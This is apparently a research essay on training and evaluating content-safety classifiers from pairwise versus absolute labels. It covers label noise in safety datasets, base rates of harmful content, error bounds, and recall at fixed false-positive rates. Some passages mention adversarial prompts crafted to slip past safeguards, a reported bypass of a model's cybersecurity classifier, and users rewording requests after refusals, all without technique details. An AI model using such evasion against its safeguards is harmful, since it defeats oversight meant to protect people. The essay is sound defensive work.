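When pairs are drawn at random, most wrong answers come from pairs of benign posts. If benign posts fell into ten equally common topics and annotators answered by topic, they would answer "different" for 90% of benign pairs. If 5% of posts were harmful, this alone would make more than 80% of all answers wrong.

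The wording of the question can reduce such mistakes. "Are these two posts alike?" encourages annotators to judge by resemblance. "Do these two posts break the same rule?" gives the wrong answer for the threat and the fraud script, and makes little sense when neither post breaks a rule. "Would the policy treat these two posts in the same way?" has the right meaning, but an annotator normally has to label each post under the policy before answering, so the team would do better to record those two labels.

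The exception is a pair of near copies, which an annotator can confidently call "same" without deciding whether either post is harmful. But random pairing rarely puts near copies together, and pairing them on purpose would break the independence the theorem requires.

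## How reliable the labels of current safety classifiers are

Same-or-different questions might be worth their drawbacks if absolute labels were scarce or often wrong. Several groups have tested the labels in safety datasets by having people or language models relabel the items. They found a lot of disagreement, but some of it concerns items that would be hard to classify however the question was asked.

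### Second opinions on hard prompts

For AIMS, the dataset behind *Paved with True Intents*, six university students relabelled prompts from WildGuardMix, a collection that developers use to train and test guardrail models. To select difficult prompts, the researchers trained three classifiers on a tenth of the data, averaged their predictions for the rest, and kept prompts with an estimated chance of harm between 35% and 65%. About 70% of these were adversarial, meaning they were worded to get a harmful request past a model's safeguards.

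The students didn't see the original labels, and they gave 27.5% of the 1,275 prompts a different one. They also disagreed with one another. On the 225 prompts that more than one student labelled, Cohen's kappa was 0.55. Kappa measures how far two annotators' agreement exceeds chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of items on which they agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each gave out the same mix of labels at random. If half the prompts were harmful, p_e would be 0.5, and a kappa of 0.55 would mean agreement on 77.5% of prompts. Kappa depends on the mix of items as well as on the annotators. In a pool where 5% of posts are harmful, two people who agreed on 95% of posts would have a kappa of only 0.47.

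These figures give a rough idea of how often each set of labels was wrong, if we assume that half the prompts are harmful, every prompt has a right answer, and mistakes are independent. Two students who are each wrong 13% of the time would disagree on about 22.5% of prompts, which matches the kappa. For a student to disagree with the original label 27.5% of the time, the original labels would have to be wrong on about 20% of prompts. The new labels would then be more accurate than the original ones but would still contain many errors.

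The researchers also trained the same model on the same prompts with each set of labels. Its average F1 score was 0.800 with the original labels and 0.811 with the new ones. The 95% intervals for two of the group's other models extend about 0.012 in each direction, so chance could account for much of this small gain. Gemma-3-12B, apparently the model in this test, had scored 0.802 without training on these prompts, so training on the original labels does not seem to have helped.

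We can't apply the 27.5% to WildGuardMix as a whole, because prompts that confuse a classifier tend to divide people too. In a pilot with 800 online comments, reported in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) found that agreement among raters was 90% for comments that an existing classifier scored below 0.1 for toxicity, but 65% for those it scored between 0.5 and 0.6.

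### Checks on ordinary items

Disagreement is also common on items not chosen for their difficulty. Oesterling and colleagues had five language models label chatbot replies about drugs and weapons from BeaverTails, a widely used safety dataset. Each pair of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the replies. The dataset has no detailed guidelines, so each model applied its own standard for what counted as unsafe. The models, which included GPT-4o, were also fairly old, and newer ones may agree more often.

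Avinash, Pareek and Hada, who work for a company that sells guardrails, relabelled a larger collection for *Protect* (2025). They had found that many labels in public datasets were based on keywords rather than context, so they asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge each item again and explain its answer. Most of its changes removed violation labels, whereas the AIMS students changed labels in both directions.

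| Items | Changed from safe to harmful | Changed from harmful to safe |
|---|---|---|
| AIMS, 1,275 hard prompts | 15.2% | 12.3% |
| *Protect*, 48,218 texts | 0.7% | 20.2% |
| *Protect*, 17,004 images | 8.0% | 12.4% |

The choice of prompts may explain part of the difference. An adversarial prompt hides its purpose, and the AIMS students changed the label from safe to harmful on 18.7% of adversarial prompts, compared with 7.0% of the others. Avinash and colleagues checked only samples of Gemini's changes. The 48,218 texts also include their test items, so a classifier's score on that test partly measures agreement with Gemini.

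*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an audit of benchmark labels by the developers of a guardrail model. They checked 1,420 cases in which the model's answer differed from the label against their own written policy. They judged the label wrong in 77% of the apparent misses but only 3% of the apparent false alarms. The prompts they considered wrongly labelled as harmful included "Tell me a joke about men" and a request for 20 paraphrases of "I hate you". With these corrections, the smaller version of the model missed 3.1% of harmful prompts instead of 9.5%.

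This count favours the model in two ways. Another company's policy might reasonably forbid some of the jokes, which would make their labels correct under that policy. The developers also reviewed only the cases where the model's answer differed from the label. If a harmless joke was labelled harmful and the model also classified it as harmful, the benchmark still counted the model's answer as correct. The audit is good evidence that many benchmark labels don't fit this developer's policy, but it doesn't show what share of all the labels are wrong.

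### Carelessness, unclear policies and real disagreement

Oesterling's team looked for the causes of disagreement in DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each rated the safety of 350 chatbot conversations. For each rater, the team fitted a short list of readable rules that predicted the person's labels, then compared those rules with ones fitted to experts' labels. Some raters had judged the user's message as well as the chatbot's reply, a mistake that better training or quality control could correct.

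Other raters objected to replies that changed the subject instead of refusing, or that asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts considered such replies safe, but this wasn't clear from the policy. Raters with different backgrounds also disagreed about what was safe. In one conversation, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. College-educated raters marked the reply as unsafe, while raters with a high-school education or less marked it as safe.

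People can genuinely and widely disagree about which comments are toxic. In their main survey, Kumar and colleagues asked 17,280 Americans to rate comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, with five people rating each comment. Raters disagreed in some way on 85% of the comments, partly because the researchers deliberately included many contentious comments and counted disagreement on any of several questions. But ratings also differed systematically between groups. With other factors held constant, the odds of calling a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for people who identified as LGBTQ+, and about a fifth lower for people who regularly saw others being targeted.

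Asking annotators to compare pairs wouldn't reduce carelessness, because a careless annotator would have two items to misread instead of one. Someone who judges the user's message instead of the reply would make the same mistake in a pair.

Same-or-different judgements wouldn't resolve real disagreement either, because strict and lenient annotators would still use different thresholds for harm, as in the example of the two pond posts.

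Same-or-different judgements are most promising where the policy is unclear, because annotators can mark two replies that change the subject as the same without knowing whether the policy allows them. But random pairing would make more of the questions depend on the unclear rule. If 10% of replies change the subject, both replies in a random pair do so 1% of the time, and exactly one does 18% of the time. In that 18% of pairs, the annotator has to make the decision that the policy left open, compared with 10% of replies when they are labelled one at a time. Pairing similar replies on purpose would avoid this, but the pairs would no longer have the independence that the bound requires.

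### How developers obtain labels now

Many developers no longer ask people to label each training example. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic generates examples from written rules. For a classifier that blocks help with chemical weapons, the rules list harmful categories, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and harmless ones, such as explaining high-school chemistry. A language model without safety training writes requests and replies for each category, and each example takes its category's label. The team then translates and paraphrases the examples, disguises some with known attack techniques, and adds harmless material from contractors. In automated tests, the system refused more than 95% of new attempts to get around its safeguards with these classifiers, compared with 14% without the classifiers.

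HaloGuard's developers used the same approach to produce about 1.26 million training and test prompts from 46 written policies. For each kind of harmful request, they also generated harmless prompts with the same topic and vocabulary but a different purpose. For example, a request for help with arson might be paired with one about investigating a fire. The developers know which prompt in each pair is harmful, so the pair contains more information than a judgement of "different", which would show only that the two labels differ.

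Other developers use models to add to or check existing labels. *GLiGuard* (2026) takes its safe and unsafe labels from the training part of WildGuardMix and uses GPT-4.1 to assign each unsafe item to a harm category. Safe items are automatically categorised as "benign", so a harmful item originally mislabelled as safe never gets a second check. *DT-Guard* (2026) uses a model to relabel data from several public datasets, compares the model's answers with the original labels, and settles the final labels through repeated votes and expert checks. It marks items with a split vote as "borderline". Its corpus has about 450,000 labelled prompts and 361,000 labelled replies.

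Classifiers can also read the policy each time they judge an item, as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard does. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test with several policies at once, where an answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference label under every policy. The larger model was correct on 46.3% of items, compared with 32.5% for the general-purpose model OpenAI built it from. OpenAI's internal version, which learned from experts' judgements, reached 52.2%. Accuracy on any single policy would be higher, but these results don't suggest that a written policy makes expert labels unnecessary. Reading the policy also takes computing power, and in some launches OpenAI used up to 16% of total compute for this kind of safety reasoning.

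### Whether labels are still scarce

Developers can now get almost any number of labels for ordinary English text, and they may not need many. The AIMS students took a median of 57 seconds per prompt, including the time to write a sentence about the user's purpose. At that pace, their 1,724 usable annotations would take about 27 hours. Training on these annotations raised the average F1 score of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from 0.749 to 0.792 across five benchmarks.

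Reliable labels are harder to get, and automated checks don't always help. When HaloGuard's developers used a language model to verify translations into Amharic, it rejected 29 of 30 harmful prompts whose translations a manual review found accurate. They switched this check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. An early version of their data contained translations of harmful prompts only, so the classifier learned to treat non-Latin scripts as a sign of harm. Even after they added harmless translations, the smaller model, trained on more than a million labelled examples, flagged 68.5% of safe prompts in the Indic languages in their tests.

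The main shortages are therefore of careful judgements on borderline items, in less common languages and in specialist fields, and of material that few people may legally hold. Random pairs are a poor way to collect such judgements because most of their items are easy. A team could instead draw pairs from a pool of difficult items, but the bound would then limit the classifier's error on that pool, not on ordinary traffic.

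### Getting more from absolute labels

A soft label records how annotators' votes were split, not just which label won the majority. If two of three annotators call a post harmful, the classifier learns to give it a two-thirds probability of being harmful. *Soft-Label Integration for Robust Toxicity Classification* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested this on questions to chatbots and their replies. Each item had three labels from people and three from language models. The questions fell into 15 categories, while the replies were labelled either toxic or not. The table gives accuracy on 2,000 test items with verified labels, averaged over groups of items.

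| Training labels | Questions | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Only items on which all annotators agreed | 30.6% | 79.7% |
| Majority vote | 73.8% | 79.2% |
| Soft labels from the share of votes | 74.8% | 85.5% |
| Soft labels with learned weights | 78.4% | 89.8% |
| 1,000 verified labels alone | 65.3% | 85.0% |

Keeping the votes requires nothing extra, and it raised accuracy on replies by six percentage points. The learned weights came from a second network that estimated how much to trust each annotator on each text, which required the 1,000 verified labels. The training method also emphasized the groups with the worst results, so the weights may not account for the whole gain.

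In the last row, a classifier trained on 1,000 verified replies was almost six points more accurate than one trained on majority votes for about 28,000 replies. For the questions, which have many more categories, 1,000 verified labels were too few. A team with a limited budget for a two-class problem may therefore do better to verify a small set than to collect many quick answers of either kind.

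More raters per item also help. In another of Kumar's pilots, ten people rated each of 200 comments. The average of two ratings was within 10% of the ten-person average for 37% of the comments. With five ratings, that share rose to 78%, and further ratings added little.

When people really disagree, a platform can sometimes avoid applying one standard to everyone. Kumar and colleagues took the scores of an existing classifier and set a separate cut-off for each participant, which improved accuracy by 86% on average. Cut-offs for demographic groups improved it by 22%. Personal cut-offs suit a filter on what one person sees, but a platform can't use them to decide whether to remove a post for everyone.

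Teams can also correct or remove doubtful labels. In the AIMS results, relabelling hard items helped a little, and adding the students' descriptions of each user's purpose raised the F1 score further, from 0.811 to 0.822. *SafeLens* (2026) describes a filter for video data that removes examples likely to harm training. The original data contained errors, including a clip with unverified medical claims labelled "safe". The filter may also discard some correct labels, but its developers accepted that loss to reduce the overall noise.

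The evidence for clearer policies is less direct. Oesterling's team identified unclear points but didn't measure whether new wording improved agreement. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues call it essential to specify what is permitted as well as what is forbidden, because otherwise the classifier blocks too many harmless requests. Before finishing their guidelines, the AIMS researchers had all six students label the same 30 prompts to find ambiguous cases. If such a trial shows that annotators don't know whether a chatbot may change the subject, researchers can add a sentence to the guidelines to settle this before labelling continues.

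## What the bound would guarantee when harmful content is rare

Most of the examples so far assume that 5% or 11% of posts are harmful. Large platforms often publish figures well below 1%. At such rates, an error limit that looks tight may still permit a classifier that never flags anything.

### How common harmful content is

According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), violent and graphic content made up 0.20–0.21% of views on Facebook and 0.14–0.15% on Instagram in the second quarter of 2026. Adult nudity and sexual activity made up 0.07–0.08% of views on Facebook. Because these figures are shares of views rather than posts, and count only what people still saw after moderation, the base rate may be different for a classifier that screens new uploads.

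Measured prevalence also depends on who labels the samples. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, to changes in reviewer training and workflows. Meta also says that the prevalence of hate speech was stable throughout 2025, but Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* covers an outside report of a steep rise.

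*ShareChat* (2025) examined chatbot conversations that users had chosen to share. Depending on the detector, between 6.8% and 9.7% contained toxic messages from the user. The rate was about 3% to 4% for Perplexity and 11% to 13% for Grok. Toxicity here includes mere rudeness, which a safety classifier would usually let through, and shared conversations may not be typical. More serious cases are much less common. OpenAI calls conversations that raise concerns about psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking "extremely rare".

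Attempts to get help with biological weapons are probably rarer still. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a review of conversations on which Anthropic's classifiers had failed to run for eleven months. A language model searched them for harmful biological content and flagged 1,197 transcripts. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Even if all 62 had been misuse, the rate would be less than one in two million exchanges.

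### How often deployed classifiers flag content

The false-positive rate is the share of benign items that a classifier flags. Developers more often publish the share of all traffic that it flags. When harm is rare, the two are nearly equal, because almost all traffic is benign.

Sharma and colleagues' first classifiers refused 0.38% of production traffic, and the system in their later *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) flagged 0.05%. Classifiers with a broader scope flag more. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it tuned the classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to be cautious, and they triggered in less than 5% of sessions. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an update in August cut the biology triggers by about 85%. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 has fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though its classifiers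 still trigger more often than those of Opus 5.

The precision Meta reports, meaning the share of its enforcement actions that are correct, averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram in the first half of 2026. Suppose that one item in 1,000 is harmful and a classifier catches every harmful item. To reach 91% precision, its false-positive rate must be about 0.01%, or one benign item in 10,000. Meta says that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items posted in one quarter of 2025, which could still mean nearly 100 million mistakes for every 100 billion items.

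A false-positive rate of 0.1% is therefore a reasonable target for a safety classifier, and not an especially strict one. Sharma's group similarly set thresholds so that a classifier flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

### When flagging nothing satisfies the bound

At a base rate of 1%, a program that flags nothing has an error of 1%. In the running example with 100,000 pairs, the tighter form of the bound limits excess error to 1.5%. The program already meets that limit, so the bound doesn't guarantee that training will produce a better classifier. The unbiased estimators have the same problem. Their penalty factor is only 1.02 at this base rate, but their limit in the same example is 3.0%.

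Random pairs contain few harmful posts to learn from. If 1% of posts are harmful, we expect 100,000 random pairs to include 98,010 with two benign posts, 1,980 with one post of each kind, and 10 with two harmful posts. Someone who answered "same" every time would be right about 98% of the time.

The next table shows how many pairs would be needed to guarantee a lower error than flagging nothing. It uses the exact identity and the constants of the running example.

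| Base rate | Pairs that differ | Pairs with two harmful posts | Pairs needed to beat flagging nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 0.25% | 9,900 |
| 1% | 1.98% | 0.01% | 227,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.0001% | 22 million |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.000001% | 2.2 billion |

Each tenfold drop in the base rate multiplies the number of pairs needed by about 100, because the limit on pair error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pairs.

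Beating that program is also a low standard. If 1% of posts are harmful, a classifier with an error of 0.5% might miss half of the harmful posts and raise no false alarms, or it might catch every harmful post and wrongly flag one benign post for every two harmful ones. Neither the bound nor the published error on w8a, the benchmark with 3% positives, distinguishes these cases.

### Adding harmful posts to the pool

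The usual remedy is to train on a pool with a much higher share of harmful posts. If half the pool is harmful, half of random pairs differ and a quarter contain two harmful posts. A program that flags nothing would then have an error of 50%, so a limit of 1.5% rules it out.

The difficulty returns when the classifier goes back to ordinary traffic. Let a be the share of harmful posts that it misses, b its false-positive rate, and p the share of the pool that is harmful. Its error in the pool is

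R = pa + (1 − p)b.

In a balanced pool, half the posts are harmful, so the false-positive rate b can be as high as twice the error rate R if all the mistakes are false alarms. An error limit of 1.5% therefore allows a false-positive rate of 3%. Suppose the classifier screens a million posts, of which one in 1,000 is harmful. It could raise about 30,000 false alarms and find at most 1,000 harmful posts, so as few as one in 31 flagged posts would be harmful.

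Even this calculation assumes that the harmful posts in the pool are typical of harmful posts in traffic, and the benign posts of benign ones. Teams often find harmful posts through user reports, keyword searches or an earlier classifier, so a subtle threat that nobody reported is less likely to enter the pool. The classifier's recall (the share of harmful posts it flags, or 1 − a) could be much lower on such threats than on the pool as a whole.

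Building the pool with an existing classifier is also circular, because that classifier must already be accurate. If one post in 1,000 is harmful and half of the posts it selects are harmful, its false-positive rate is already 0.1% or lower. Weaker screening leaves the share of harmful posts in the pool too low. In one of the systems that Sharma and colleagues tested, a first classifier that used little compute passed about 10% of traffic to a more accurate one. Even if the first classifier passed on every harmful exchange, the share of harmful exchanges would rise only tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%.

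*Pairwise Supervision Can Provably Elicit a Decision Boundary* points out that class assignment in a balanced pool also requires a few absolute labels. But if people built the pool by reading posts and picking out the harmful ones, the team already has an absolute label for every post and doesn't need pair answers.

### The price of a 0.1% false-positive rate

Guaranteeing a false-positive rate of at most 0.1% from a balanced pool requires a classification error of at most 0.05%, which corresponds to a pair error of about 0.1%. With the constants of the running example, the pair error after m pairs is at most 9.43/√m. Lowering this bound to 0.1% takes about 89 million pairs.

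| Training data | Number needed |
|---|---|
| Pair answers, exact identity | 89 million |
| Absolute labels | 356 million |
| Pair answers, published form | 356 trillion |

The very large figure in the last row comes from the published conversion from pair error to pointwise error. If the exact identity replaces that conversion, training from pairs needs fewer posts than training from labels, 178 million compared with 356 million, though both figures come from upper limits.

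The bound remains loose because it holds for every score function in the family at once and for any amount of label noise. It shrinks only like 1/√m, so tightening the limit thirtyfold, from 1.5% to 0.05%, takes about 900 times as much data.

Better rates are possible when the Bayes error is zero. If a family contains N classifiers and one of them fits all m training examples without a mistake, its true error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

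(log N + log(1/δ))/m.

This standard bound shrinks like 1/m because a classifier with a substantial error is very unlikely to get every example right. A linear classifier with 500 weights, each stored in 16 bits, can take at most 2^8000 forms, so the target requires about 11 million absolute labels or 5.6 million pairs. When the Bayes error R* is small but not zero, the excess error shrinks roughly like √(R*/m) + 1/m, and the slower first term eventually becomes the larger one. Annotators of safety data often disagree about borderline items, so the faster 1/m rate may apply more to obvious cases than to difficult ones.

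A balanced pool also requires more pairs than most teams need. An error limit of 0.05% caps the share of missed harmful posts at 0.1% as well, which is much stricter than most teams need. A team that would accept a recall of 80% could use a pool in which only about 0.5% of posts are harmful. An error limit of 0.0995% in that pool guarantees b ≤ 0.1% and a ≤ 20%, and takes about 22.5 million pairs.

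The reduction in harmful posts is even larger, from about 89 million different posts in the balanced design to about 224,000 in the 0.5% pool. The pairs from the 0.5% pool can also determine which class is harmful, because most of its posts are benign. But this design still needs 22.5 million pair answers, far more than any of the annotation projects described earlier collected. The calculation also assumes that the answers are correct and that the classifier family contains a perfect classifier.

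### Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

A safety team would normally set a limit α on the false-positive rate, then look for the classifier that catches the most harmful content within that limit. The corresponding guarantee would be that, with high probability, the trained classifier's false-positive rate is at most α plus a small tolerance, and its recall is within a small tolerance of the best achievable at a false-positive rate of α.

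Such a guarantee doesn't depend on the base rate of the traffic, as long as the mix of posts within each class stays the same. The base rate then affects only the workload. At one harmful item per 1,000, a classifier with 80% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate would correctly flag 800 items in a million and wrongly flag about 1,000.

The theorem for CIPS can't directly give this guarantee, because it covers only the boundary at a score of zero. A classifier trained on a balanced pool should flag a post if it is more likely than not to be harmful in that pool. But a post with a 50% chance of being harmful in that pool has only a 0.1% chance in traffic where 0.1% of posts are harmful. A team would therefore raise the threshold, and the theorem doesn't limit the error at the higher threshold.

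After training, a team can check the false-positive rate with far less data. If a classifier flags none of 2,995 random benign posts that were not used to train it or choose its threshold, its false-positive rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. The team needs almost no labels for this check, because the share of ordinary traffic that the classifier flags is approximately an upper limit on its false-positive rate.

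Recall takes much more work to check. Estimating it to within five percentage points requires up to about 385 known harmful posts. At a base rate of 0.1%, a team would have to read about 385,000 random posts to find that many.

Pair answers could also be used to estimate recall. Each pair that truly differs contains one harmful post and one benign post, so the average number of posts the classifier flags in such a pair is its recall plus its false-positive rate. Subtracting the false-positive rate gives recall, even if nobody has labelled which post is harmful. But the amount of reading is the same, since it takes about 193,000 random pairs to find 385 that differ.

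Mistakes can overwhelm this estimate. If annotators wrongly answered "different" for 1% of matching pairs, about five in six of the "different" answers would be wrong. Absolute labels have a similar weakness. If annotators called 1% of benign posts harmful, they would produce about ten false labels for every truly harmful post.

### Existing guarantees for similarity scores

*A Probabilistic Theory of Supervised Similarity Learning for Pointwise ROC Curve Optimization* (Vogel, Bellet and Clémençon, 2018) gives a guarantee with the right form, but for pairs of items. A ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes, and "pointwise" means that training targets one point on the curve. One of the paper's examples is an identity check that compares a photo taken at an airport with a database of passport photos. The operator sets a limit on false matches and wants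 to find as many true matches as possible.

Their method learns a score between 0 and 1 for how likely two items are to share a class. It maximises the average score of matching pairs while keeping the average score of differing pairs below α. The data are n labelled items, from which the method forms every possible pair. If the family contains the best possible score, then with probability at least 1 − δ both the shortfall in recall and the excess over α are at most

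Φ = (2c/κ)√(V/n) + (2/κ)(1 + 1/κ)√(log(6/δ)/(n − 1)).

Here c is a fixed constant and V is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family is. The constant κ must be no larger than either the share of matching pairs or the share of differing pairs.

The tolerance shrinks like 1/√n but grows like 1/κ² when one kind of pair is rare. At a base rate of 1%, κ can be at most 0.0198. With δ = 0.05, the second term alone exceeds 1 unless n is at least about 130 million, so the theorem guarantees nothing with fewer labelled items.

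Vogel and colleagues also analysed training on a sample of the differing pairs, which saves computation. The tolerance for that version is much tighter when a class is rare, because it depends on the number of items in the smallest class instead of on κ. With 130 million items, of which 1.3 million are harmful, and a family with a VC dimension of one, the tolerance is about three percentage points if the team samples enough pairs, which is still 30 times the target of 0.1%.

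Under a low-noise condition, the shortfall in recall can shrink as fast as n^(−3/4). Low noise doesn't improve the guarantee on false alarms, because the excess over the false-positive limit still shrinks like 1/√n.

The rates also have a different meaning for pairs. A false positive in their setting is a differing pair that the score treats as a match. For a classifier that labels single items, this happens when it misjudges exactly one of the two, with probability

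a(1 − b) + b(1 − a).

A classifier with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% on single posts would therefore have a false-positive rate of 20.1% on pairs. At a base rate of 1%, its recall on pairs would be about 99.8%, because nearly all matching pairs contain two benign posts. Capping the false-positive rate on pairs at 0.1% would mean missing at most 0.1% of harmful posts, as it did with the balanced pool. The theorem limits false positives on pairs, but to control false alarms on single posts, a team would have to cap the share of matching pairs that the classifier labels as different. When harm is rare, that share is about twice the false-positive rate on single posts.

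Scott and Nowak (2005) and Clémençon and Vayatis (2010) had already studied the problem for ordinary classification, where the rates refer to single items. A team with absolute labels can therefore start from theory that addresses its goal. Later work on pairs and contrastive groups, including Nong and Ledent's, has mostly bounded average losses, which don't determine recall at a chosen false-positive rate.

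### New topics and users who adapt

All these guarantees apply only to future items drawn from the same distribution as the training data. They also limit only the average error, so a classifier with an error of 0.05% could be wrong about every post on a topic that makes up 0.05% of the pool. If a news event made that topic 20 times as common, those mistakes alone would raise the error to 1%. If the pool contained no posts on a topic, the bound wouldn't limit the classifier's error on that topic.

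The mix of content changes quickly. According to Meta, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose by about a third between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026 because of real-world events. A change in prevalence alone needn't affect recall or the false-positive rate, but new events can also bring unfamiliar images and wording.

The policy can also change. For its August update, Anthropic rewrote the rules on which biology requests its classifier should block, then produced new training data and retrained the classifier. A bound for the old classifier only covers error under the old rules. If new rules changed the correct label for 1% of posts, about 2% of the existing same-or-different answers would become wrong.

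Users who adapt to the classifier create a harder problem. Someone who wants to get past it can reword a request after each refusal, so their requests are no longer random draws from past traffic. If a classifier misses 0.1% of harmful requests and each rewording independently has that chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is 63%. Real attempts aren't independent, and a person who learns from each refusal may need far fewer. Collecting more pairs from past traffic would tighten the bound on average error, but the bound still wouldn't cover the requests that such a person writes.

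Developers respond by retraining, which can change both kinds of error. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that after researchers reported a way around the model's cybersecurity safeguards, a new classifier blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The team then has to remeasure the false-positive rate on traffic from users who are already responding to the new classifier.
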